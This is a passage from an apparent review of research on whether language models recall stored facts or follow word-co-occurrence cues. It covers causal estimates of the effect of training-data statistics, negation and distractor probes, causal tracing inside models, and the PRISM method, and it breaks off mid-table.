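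Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, avoided the problem with rare correct answers by starting from false outputs and working backwards. For each false output, their algorithm searched for the fragment of the prompt most strongly associated with it, using a measure similar to PMI. They then replaced the rest of the prompt with other words and checked whether the false output reappeared. When the fragment was half as long as the original prompt, the false output reappeared 42.5% of the time for OLMo-7B and 46.5% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

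In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarize a research paper from a link and instead described a much more famous one, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". It named the same paper when similar links appeared among random words or after a sentence about a cat.

Because OLMo-7B's training text is public, Sun and colleagues could calculate what share of the documents containing the fragment also contain the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the fragment reproduced the false output. The result is more recent than Kang and Choi's and concerns falsehoods directly. It also covers errors other than false facts, including nonexistent software packages and references. The algorithm had selected the fragments because they trigger the output.

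*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) similarly reports that the verb tense OLMo-2 models predict for a given year is closer to the co-occurrence counts in their training text than to random baselines. Neither result shows whether changing the counts would change a model's answers.

### What would change if the counts changed

The direct way to find out would be to alter the counts, train the model again and compare its answers. That is expensive, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tried to estimate the result from existing models in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They considered three ways in which a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in ___":

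- Exact match: it repeats the place from a training sentence with the same wording.
- Template and answer: it names the place that appears most often with "was born in", whoever the subject is.
- Subject and answer: it names the place that shares the most sentences with Obama (Chicago, in their illustration), whatever the relation is.

They first drew a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first directly influences the second. In their graph, facts about the world influence which words appear together and which sentences people write. The model is trained on those sentences, and the model and the prompt together produce the answer.

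The graph helps identify confounders, which are factors that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. For the subject-and-answer hypothesis, the supposed cause is that an object ranks first among those that appear with the subject. The confounder is the number of sentences the object shares with the subject. An object with thousands of shared sentences is more likely to rank first, and the model has also had more opportunity to learn about it.

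Backdoor adjustment removes the influence of a measured confounder by comparing cases within groups where it is roughly constant, then averaging over the groups. For a cause X, an outcome Y and a confounder Z, the formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values z of the confounder, and "do" means setting X rather than merely observing it. Suppose that among pairs with 101 to 1,000 shared sentences, a model names the first-ranked object 30% of the time and the second-ranked object 10% of the time. Among pairs with more than 1,000, it names them 50% and 40% of the time. The differences are 20 and 10 points, so if the groups are equally large, the adjusted effect is 15 points. (These numbers are invented.) Elazar and colleagues used five ranges of counts.

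To make the comparison even closer, the researchers used matching, which pairs each case with a similar one that lacks the supposed cause. Safari, the web browser, appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google, so they compared how often a model answers "Apple" with how often it answers "Google" for the same subject and template.

"Apple" is also the correct answer to "Safari is a product of ___", so a model that had stored this fact would look as if it followed the co-occurrence count. The researchers therefore added 194 "anti-patterns", templates that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "Safari was sold to ___". A model that ignores the relation should still answer "Apple". BERT answered "Boeing", so it did not follow the count on this prompt. But it completed "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France", which makes the sentence false.

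The table shows the average treatment effect for each hypothesis, in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Template and answer | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 retrained versions of BERT-base (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

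The controls scored as expected on the subject-and-answer measure. An imaginary model that always named the most frequent object scored 100, one that always gave the correct object scored 0.23, and untrained models scored close to zero. RoBERTa was the exception among the trained models, because the template influenced it strongly and the subject only weakly. The researchers trained it on the same text as BERT, so the difference must come from its design or training method.

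The averages also hide large differences between relations. Across the 25 retrained models, the effect of subject-and-answer co-occurrence was 57.73 points for manufacturers and 57.64 for capitals, but 1.93 for places of birth and 0.01 for occupations. Obama's birthplace is a poor example of this heuristic because, on this measure, co-occurrence hardly affected answers about birthplaces.

### Why 18.54 points is not 18.54% of answers

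*Measuring Causal Effects* reports an effect of 18.54 percentage points for BERT-base. This is the difference between how often BERT names the object that appears most often with the subject and how often it would name that object if it did not rank first. The paper interprets the effect as the share of all predictions that rest on the first-ranked object, but this does not follow, because the same effect can correspond to different shares of the answers that name that object. If a model names the first-ranked object on 30 of 100 prompts and would have named it on 11.5 if it did not rank first, co-occurrence decided 18.5 of those 30 answers, or 62%. If the numbers were 90 and 71.5, the effect would be the same size, but co-occurrence would have decided only 21% of those answers.

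The effect is also a net figure. If a high rank made the model choose an object on 25% of prompts and avoid it on 6.5%, the effect would still be 18.5 points, although the rank had changed 31.5% of the answers. The prompt set includes many anti-patterns, so the figure would probably differ for ordinary questions. The effect is not the share of BERT's errors that co-occurrence causes, since the most frequent object is often the correct one.

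Unmeasured confounders could make the estimate too high or too low. Apple probably appears in so many sentences with Safari because it makes Safari, and some of those sentences state that fact directly. The adjustment for this hypothesis accounts for the number of shared sentences but not for how clearly they state the fact. If the objects of clearly stated facts tend to rank first, and such facts are also easier to learn, part of the 18.54 points reflects facts that BERT had stored. The ranges are also wide. Paris shares ten times as many sentences with France as with Germany, yet both pairs fall in the range above 1,000.

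Counting only sentences that contain the subject's name misses those that refer to the subject in another way. The resulting count can rank the wrong object first, which would usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the untestable assumption that there are no hidden confounders. They left for later work a sensitivity analysis, which would estimate how much bias such confounders could introduce.

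The anti-patterns are also ambiguous. A model could produce "Paris is not the capital of France" because it relies on the co-occurrence count regardless of the relation, or because it has stored the fact about Paris but fails to process the word "not". We think the study is good evidence that co-occurrence influences BERT's answers, especially for relations such as manufacturer and capital, but we would not treat its figures as precise.

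### Hiding words from the model

Another approach is to hide part of a sentence and see how much worse the model becomes at filling the gap. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, did this with BERT and similar models, using almost 4.8 million samples built from Wikipedia sentences. One sentence about Columbus gives his dates of birth, then continues "died 20 May 1506 was an Italian explorer". The model has to supply the date of death. The researchers hid one of four groups of words, always the same number from each:

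- the words that determine the fact, here "Columbus" and "died"
- the words nearest to the gap, here "died" and "was"
- the words with the highest PMI with the answer, here "Columbus" and "explorer"
- words chosen at random

The table gives the percentage of gaps that each model filled correctly.

| Model | Nothing else hidden | Fact-determining words hidden | Nearest words hidden | High-PMI words hidden | Random words hidden |
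|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 36.9 | 22.1 | 2.7 | 19.0 | 27.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 42.8 | 28.3 | 9.0 | 21.2 | 32.7 |
| SpanBERT-large | 52.2 | 36.9 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 39.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 47.6 | 23.0 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 24.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models depend most on nearby words, then on co-occurring words, and least on the words that determine the fact. But hiding the nearest words also damages the grammar around the gap. Without "died" and "was", it is no longer clear that the sentence needs a date.

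Hiding random words gives some idea of how much harm any missing words do. It lowered BERT-large's score by 9.8 points, while hiding the words nearest the answer lowered it by 34.2. But random words are usually scattered through the sentence, so this control doesn't reproduce the single long gap left by hiding the nearest words. On average, the researchers hid four words around an answer of almost two words, in a sentence of 23, which left about six missing words in a row.

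The differences between models suggest that the long gap matters. SpanBERT is trained to fill in hidden runs of neighbouring words. With the nearest words hidden, it still filled about a third as many blanks correctly as it did with the full sentence, while BERT-large filled only 7% as many. SpanBERT also differs from BERT in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. A better test would hide an equally long run elsewhere in the sentence, or replace the nearest words with others that keep the grammar intact. Without such a test, we can infer little from the result for nearby words about where models get their facts.

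Grammar is less of a problem when comparing high-PMI words with fact-determining words, since neither group has to be next to the gap. Hiding the high-PMI words hurt all four models more, by 3 points in BERT-large and 10 in SpanBERT. However, the two groups share 44% of their words, including "Columbus".

Sentences also contain clues that the definition of fact-determining words leaves out. If the words "Columbus" and "died" are hidden, the birth date and "Italian explorer" still identify Columbus, and a model that stored his date of death could use those clues to retrieve it. A modest loss therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the subject.

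Li and colleagues also checked whether dependence on each group of words correlated with better answers to short template questions about the same facts. For BERT-large, the correlation was 0.14 for fact-determining words, −0.16 for nearby words and almost zero for high-PMI words. The first two results fit the view that a model answers more reliably when its prediction depends on the subject and relation, but the correlations are weak.

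### Facts that training text rarely mentions

Co-occurrence could also affect accuracy in a less troubling way. Documents that mention both Dante and Florence often say that he was born there, so a high count may just mean that the model had many chances to learn the fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) examined how accuracy depends on the number of these chances. They used software that matches names to database entries to count the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer.

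BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when the subject and answer appeared together in about 10 documents, and more than 55% when they appeared together in 10,000. The count is a rough measure of exposure. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest did not help.

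Questions about rare facts do not seem to be unusually difficult in themselves, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model on altered text, which Elazar and colleagues had considered impractical. They took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a second model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remaining 70% or so of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents, but changed little on questions with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong.

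This is stronger causal evidence than any correlation, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from losing the co-occurrence or losing the statements of the fact, because deleting the documents removes both. To separate the two, researchers would need training text that states the fact without the co-occurrence, which is also one of the proposed remedies.

Most facts appear rarely in training text, and collecting more text does not necessarily help. Kandpal and colleagues compared the counts for the same questions in five collections and found that the questions ranked in much the same order in each, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that even country names are distributed very unevenly in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, where a few of 215 countries and territories dominate and most appear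 far less often.

Larger models do better on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend in BLOOM's results and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times BLOOM's size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. As a forecast, that now looks too pessimistic because it was based on changes in size alone. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, although that test did not use the same rare questions.

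Recent work still finds that frequency matters. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Across 16 of these models from four families, parameter count and the topic's frequency in training text together explained 60% of the variation in how well models recalled references. Within a single family, they explained 74% to 94%.

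Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages over the course of its training. By the end, the logarithm of the number of documents containing both a fact's subject and object had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. This correlation describes the average trend over many facts, and predictions about single facts are much less certain. In English, predicting a correct answer whenever subject and object shared at least 108 documents was right for 82% of the facts. But OLMo answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been almost as accurate.

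A positive relation between counts and accuracy is what we would expect whether models learn facts from repetition or follow a shallow cue. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked inside OLMo and GPT-J for signs of something more specific than a link between two words. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they fitted a single formula,

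o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the model's internal vector for the musician, o is the vector from which it produces the instrument, and W and b are a matrix and a vector that stay the same for every musician. The same formula should lead from Miles Davis to the trumpet and from Cat Stevens to the guitar. To test it, they used it to alter the vector for one musician and checked whether the model then named another musician's instrument.

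The formula worked better for relations whose subjects and objects appear together more often, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone. In OLMo-7B, the test succeeded more than 90% of the time for relations whose pairs appeared together in about 1,000 or more stretches of training text on average. So where these counts are high, the model often has a procedure that applies the relation to the subject, which is close to what recall requires. This is evidence against treating every correct answer with a high count as a lucky result of word association.

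Low counts do not rule out correct answers. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples. The formula worked for only 44% of them, and Merullo and colleagues do not know how the model gets the others right.

If models have a general preference for frequent words, further training on less frequent answers might weaken it. Kang and Choi tried this with GPT-J, using 70% of the LAMA facts for training and the rest for testing. They fine-tuned one copy after removing the half of the training facts whose objects were most probable given the subject, and another after removing a random half. The first copy learned more of the rare training facts and fewer of the frequent ones. On the test facts, the two copies did about equally well at every level of frequency.

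That result is less surprising if GPT-J never learned many of the test facts. A model trained on the fact that one village is in Ethiopia can't infer from that where another village is, and weakening its preference for frequent words cannot add facts it never stored.

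## Ignoring negation and following distracting words

Researchers can edit the question for any model, whereas they can count co-occurrences only when the training text is public. Suppose a model completes "Birds can ___" with "fly" only because "birds" and "fly" often appear together. Changing "can" to "cannot" reverses the meaning but leaves that association intact, so the model should still answer "fly". Putting "Talk?" in front of the original sentence doesn't change the question, but it adds a word associated with a different answer, so the model may switch to "talk". A model that recalls what birds can do and uses the whole sentence should drop "fly" after "cannot" and keep it after "Talk?".

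Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested models by adding either a negation or a distracting word to LAMA's questions. BERT-large wrongly completed "Birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly" and "Talk? Birds can [MASK]" with "talk".

### Adding "not" to LAMA

For the first test, Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's templates, which gave them 42,867 negated sentences. They compared how five models completed the original and negated versions. The overlap is the percentage of pairs with the same first answer. The rank correlation compares how the model orders all its candidate words for each version, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The results below are for BERT-large and the version of ELMo, an older type of network, trained on the most text.

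| Facts | BERT-large: correlation | BERT-large: overlap | ELMo: correlation | ELMo: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places of birth (Google-RE) | 88.3 | 20.1% | 96.0 | 22.9% |
| Places of death (Google-RE) | 87.0 | 13.2% | 95.9 | 80.7% |
| One-to-one relations (T-REx) | 47.2 | 22.7% | 93.0 | 56.5% |
| Many-to-one relations (T-REx) | 84.8 | 45.0% | 96.3 | 89.4% |
| Many-to-many relations (T-REx) | 88.9 | 54.2% | 96.2 | 80.5% |
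| Common sense (ConceptNet) | 88.6 | 31.3% | 96.2 | 53.5% |
| Rewritten questions (SQuAD) | 86.5 | 41.9% | 96.4 | 53.1% |

BERT-large completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". It gave "Plato" a higher probability after "Platonism is not named after" than after "Platonism is named after". But it completed some negated sentences correctly, such as "Lexus is not owned by Ferrari". After "The capital of X is not", its top completions were words like "listed" and "known", which are more natural than the name of a city.

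A reviewer of the paper questioned whether a high correlation between the rankings for a question and its negation means much. "Einstein was not born in ___" still calls for a place, so places should rank above verbs with or without "not". In response, Kassner and Schütze compared the rankings for pairs of ordinary questions about different subjects, such as Einstein's and Newton's places of birth. These were usually less alike than the rankings for a question and its negation. The exceptions were dates of birth and one-to-one relations.

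This control shows that "not" usually changes the ranking less than a new subject does. The same would be true of a model that handled negation perfectly, since it would only need to demote the correct answer. LAMA's list has 21,000 words. If a model moved the top word to the bottom and left the rest in order, the correlation would be 1 − 6/21,001, or 99.97 on the scale used here. A high correlation is therefore no evidence that a model ignores "not".

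The overlap is more informative, but it also includes questions that the model originally got wrong. BERT-large answered only 7,034 of the 20,006 many-to-one questions correctly. If a model wrongly names Renault as the owner of Lexus, repeating "Renault" after "not owned by" makes a true sentence. The 45% overlap for these relations is therefore not the share of negated sentences that BERT made false. (The probabilities were no help in sorting them, because no single cut-off separated valid answers from invalid ones.)

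*What BERT Is Not* (Allyson Ettinger, 2020) had reported a similar weakness, using small sets of sentences in the style of psycholinguistic experiments. Later work qualified both results. According to the review of this research in *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some BERT-type models do respond to negation when the sentence gives them enough context.

### Can a model learn "not" by filling gaps?

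Negated sentences are rarer than positive ones, so BERT may have been trained on too few of them. To test this, Kassner and Schütze trained a new copy of BERT-base on an artificial text with equal numbers of negated and positive sentences. The text described 200 subjects using ten pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". The subjects formed ten groups, and all members of a group had the same properties. If a subject x was good, "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true.

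The training data included every positive and negative sentence for 140 of the subjects. For the other 60, it included only one kind, and the researchers kept the other kind for testing. A model that had learned the pattern from the first 140 subjects could infer the missing sentences.

BERT scored 0.9 on sentences it had seen and 0.2 on new ones. In the paper's appendix, however, the score on new sentences levels off at around 0.5, which is no better than guessing because half of the adjectives are correct for any subject. Either score shows that BERT had memorized sentences without learning how "not" changes their meaning.

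Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned BERT to label sentences as true or false, and it labelled every unseen sentence correctly. They conclude that BERT can learn negation from labelled examples. But labelling a sentence is a different task from completing one, and the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning would also have improved the completions.

### Misprimes

For the second test, Kassner and Schütze used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word, or misprime, in front of each. They made four versions, shown here for "Munich is located in ___":

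- Version A uses a random word ("Dinosaurs?").
- Version B uses the correct answer to another question about the same relation ("Somalia?").
- Version C uses a word that BERT had ranked highly for this question, but with a probability at least 30% lower than the correct answer's ("Prussia?").
- Version D uses the same word as C, then inserts 20 short sentences such as "Good to know." before the question.

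The table shows how far accuracy fell from 100%, in percentage points.

| Facts | Questions | A: random word | B: same relation | C: plausible word | D: plausible word, then 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places of birth | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| One-to-one relations | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Many-to-one relations | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Many-to-many relations | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
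| Common sense | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

On many-to-one relations, a plausible misprime lowered BERT's score by 59.9 points, and by 41.2 points when 20 neutral sentences separated it from the question. A random word lowered the score by 22.1 points, so an odd word at the start does not explain the whole drop. Of the 386 birthplace questions BERT had answered correctly, it got only 2 right when a plausible city was placed in front of the question.

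Version C is a severe test because it uses the wrong answers that BERT already ranked as most likely. BERT correctly predicted Moscow as the birthplace of the writer Anatoly Alexine, but Kiev was close behind, and adding "Kiev?" raised Kiev's probability to nearly 1. Version B doesn't select words this way, yet accuracy on many-to-one relations still fell by 48.3 points. One-to-one relations such as capitals, where BERT's original accuracy was highest, were least affected in versions B to D. This suggests that misprimes do less damage to facts that a model has learned well.

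Kassner and Schütze infer that BERT relies mainly on matching the prompt to similar text, not on knowledge. A less damaging explanation is that names often recur within a passage, so repeating one is a reasonable way to predict ordinary text. Kassner and Schütze also assume, without testing this, that people would ignore the misprimes. In a more natural example, BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of" with "Antioch" instead of the expected "Jerusalem". Tancred also fought at the siege of Antioch, so BERT's answer is arguably true.

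### From Honda to "Japanese"

In versions B to D, the misprime is itself a possible answer, so BERT only has to copy it. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used distractors that usually don't contain an answer. They took questions from 39 relations and put a statement from a different relation before each question. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters gave "French" as the original language of *A Secret*, but "Japanese" when the question came after the statement "Honda Civic, produced by Honda".

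Cheng and colleagues call this class-based (mis)generalization. The model first infers the class of the answer from the question, here a language. It then picks a feature that can lead to a member of that class. Honda has many features, such as its products and its country, but only its country leads to a language. Combining "language" with "Japan" gives "Japanese". The same process gives the right answer when the feature comes from the right subject, and occasionally when it comes from the distractor.

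Across 106 million combinations of statement and question, accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama-3 and from 38.2% to 35.3% for Mistral. Yet 38.3% of Llama-3's answers and 48.0% of Mistral's changed. Most of these changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out.

The researchers attributed a word to the distracting statement if it ranked in the top three with the statement but outside the top ten without it. Such a word was the first answer in about 25% of cases for Llama-3, 27% for Mistral and 34% for Pythia. The researchers examined 500 of these words by hand and found that 81.6% could be traced to a feature of the statement, 84.4% belonged to the class the question asked for, and 71.0% met both conditions.

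If the two conditions were unrelated, 68.9% of the words would meet both, which is close to the observed percentage. So the question and the statement may each influence the answer separately.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at which word each layer of the network favoured. In one Llama-3 example, the top word was "languages" in several middle layers, then "English", and became "Japanese" only at the last layer. They found two competing pathways by adding noise to parts of the prompt and restoring the model's original internal values one at a time. Information about the question's subject began reaching the final position, where the model forms its answer, at around layer 8, and information from the statement began arriving there at around layer 17. Both pathways were active whichever answer the model gave.

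They then blocked the statement's pathway at layers 17 and 24 on 1,000 prompts where the statement had determined the model's answer. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer based on the question. The average probability of the statement's answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, compared with 21.0% when they blocked two random layers. The problem also occurred in a larger model, Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, where the first answer still came from the statement in about 24% of cases.

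These results rule out a simple form of word association, in which a model names whatever goes best with the most prominent word. If Llama-3 did this, it would answer "car" or "Civic" after seeing "Honda", regardless of the question. Llama-3's answer actually depends on the relation in the question, as recall requires, but the model takes the subject from the wrong sentence.

Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that the model uses abstract classes in a way that co-occurrence can't explain. Their evidence also fits a simpler account, in which "language" raises the scores of all languages and "Honda" raises the scores of words related to Japan, so both raise the score of "Japanese". Zhou and colleagues describe ordinary factual completions similarly. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" contribute separately to "Italy".

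Negation doesn't fit this additive scheme. "Not" can apply to anything, so on its own it doesn't make any particular answer more likely. A model has to combine it with the words it negates.

### Negation in newer models

In 2023, Truong and colleagues found that larger models were no better at handling negation and were sometimes worse, and that only training to follow instructions helped, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). That paper also reports that models are still sensitive to form, with accuracy differing sharply depending on whether a negation used the word "not" or a prefix with the same meaning.

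Zhou and colleagues tested six open models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models had to rank the right answer above the answer to the opposite prompt. They did so for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negative ones, where guessing would score 50%. In at least 95% of pairs, adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction, but often not far enough to rank the right answer first.

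The researchers trace many of these failures to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. Heads in the later layers promoted words associated with the concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian", even after "not". When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negative prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They chose the layer that worked best on those same prompts, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

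In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) included newer commercial models. They asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted repeated answers only when the model had answered the original question correctly, which avoids the problem with LAMA's overlap figures. The table shows how often four of their eight models repeated the original answer on the two sets of factual prompts.

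| Model | PopQA (questions) | RippleEdits (sentences to complete) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 49.0% |

When the models changed their answers, the new answer was almost always of the right type, such as another city. The models may have repeated some answers because the questions were strange. Few people ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model trained to be helpful might treat "not" as a mistake. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but not that they were natural. This explanation works less well for unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where the models repeated their answers more often.

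As with BERT's "Paris is not the capital of France", a repeated answer may reflect a failure to apply "not" to a stored fact. Yoon and colleagues found signs of this inside Gemma 3 12B, where one attention head helps retrieve the original answer from words such as "Spain". The head's attention to those words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled negation correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the original answer. The models also repeated answers more often when they had been more confident in them.

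Both studies find that "not" has an effect inside the model, but that this effect is often too weak to change the answer. Yoon and colleagues strengthened it with training that required a larger correction for more confident answers. The training raised the share of changed answers from 46.9% to 85.0% on five sets of questions outside the training data.

### Distractors in newer models

An irrelevant sentence can weaken a correct answer even if it suggests no alternative. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how different texts placed before "The capital of Germany is" changed the score of "Berlin", which models turn into a probability. "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered the score by 2.6, and a sentence about computers performing mathematical simulations lowered it by 2.3. A drop of 2.3 makes "Berlin" about a tenth as likely as before, relative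 to a word whose score stays the same. The word "Calculator" lowered the score by only 0.2.

Kukreja and colleagues studied five open models from before 2025, the oldest being GPT-2 XL. Adding irrelevant text left the models' internal information about the subject essentially unchanged but interfered with their use of it. Preventing about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on four other tasks.

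Larger models resist some distractors better than smaller models do, but resist others less well. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) compares models of different sizes from Cerebras-GPT, an open model family. When the added text stated a false answer, the boost to that answer's score fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. For words from irrelevant sentences, the boost rose from 3.02 to 4.61. False answers are closer than irrelevant words to Kassner and Schütze's plausible misprimes, so this part of the problem shrank with size.

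Simple irrelevant text now does little harm to average scores. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open models still solved short deductions with 32 irrelevant rules added, and several made no errors with 128. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. GPT-5.5's accuracy without intermediate reasoning fell by only 0.9 points, from 50.0%.

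Accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, so the average understates the changes, as it did when researchers reworded questions. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times with the invented words and 20 times without them. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, accuracy fell by 11.0 points for GPT-5.5, 27.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 51.6 for Mistral Large 3, after a correction for random variation. The affected questions differed from model to model. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its drop on such questions from 11.8 to 7.6 points. Word association can't explain these changes, because invented words have no associations with any answer.

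Distracting text does more harm when it resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from 2025 on 11 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with a random document and by 38.3% with misleading text written for the particular question. The average gives extra weight to the lowest scores, and the largest drops came on tests where the model had to find answers in documents. The type of text mattered less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions without documents, where accuracy fell from 84.4% to 72.0% with a random document and to 69.8% with the misleading text. None of these studies repeats Kassner and Schütze's misprime test on the strongest current models, so it is unclear whether a single plausible name can still displace a fact that such a model has stored.

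## Telling recall from guessing

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have recalled her birthplace or guessed it from her Swedish-sounding name. Both processes depend on the name and give the same answer, so rewording the question often can't show which one the model used. Some researchers have therefore looked inside models to see which parts an answer depends on. Others have asked a model for a fact directly, then checked whether it uses that fact to answer a related question.

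### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on each prompt under three conditions:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its internal vector for every position and layer.
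- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at a single position and layer, and let the model finish.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information that the answer needs. The size of this recovery is the indirect effect:

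indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, in layer 15 at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which was expected because the model produces its answer there, but the peak at the subject was a new finding.

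Besides attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. At the end of the subject's name, the feed-forward networks had an average effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers store facts. In their account, these networks receive a vector that identifies the Space Needle and add what the model has learned about it, and attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

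They supported this by editing the weights of one such network to insert new facts, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time in a standard test. Later research showed that editing weights elsewhere can also change a fact, so this result is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it seems.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information travels. With prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the last position from attending to the subject's name across a few neighbouring layers, then measured how much less likely "Apple" became. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which state the relation,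 reduced it by 35% to 45%, and these words mattered in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues describe a process with three steps:

1. Feed-forward networks in the early layers enrich the vector at the end of the subject's name. For "Iron Man", the words this vector most strongly suggests come to include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor".
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last position.
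3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the matching word from the subject's vector.

Enrichment alone doesn't show that a model has stored facts. The measure counts uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, so a model that had stored only which words appear with "Iron Man" would also score well.

The extraction step is closer to recall because it depends on the relation. In 68.2% of the questions, the word that attention promoted most strongly in at least one layer of GPT-2 XL was the model's final answer. That word had ranked only about 1,000th, on average, among the words associated with the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the subject's strongest association.

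### Sorting answers by how the model could have reached them

Both studies analysed only correct answers and treated them as recalled. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, which they revised in 2025, argue that such a sample mixes recall with lucky guesses. Their method, PRISM, sorts a model's completions before anyone looks inside it, using three criteria:

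- Does the completion state a fact of the right type, such as a place for a question about birthplace?
- Is the model confident? They count an answer as confident if it ranks in the top three for at least five wordings of the question.
- Could the answer come from a heuristic rather than a stored fact?

The criteria give four scenarios. The examples below are from GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | How the researchers find examples | Prompt | Completion |
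|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences where the next word is not a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" | "the" |
| Guess | Little-read subjects, with an answer that appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" | "Russia" (correct answer: Berlin) |
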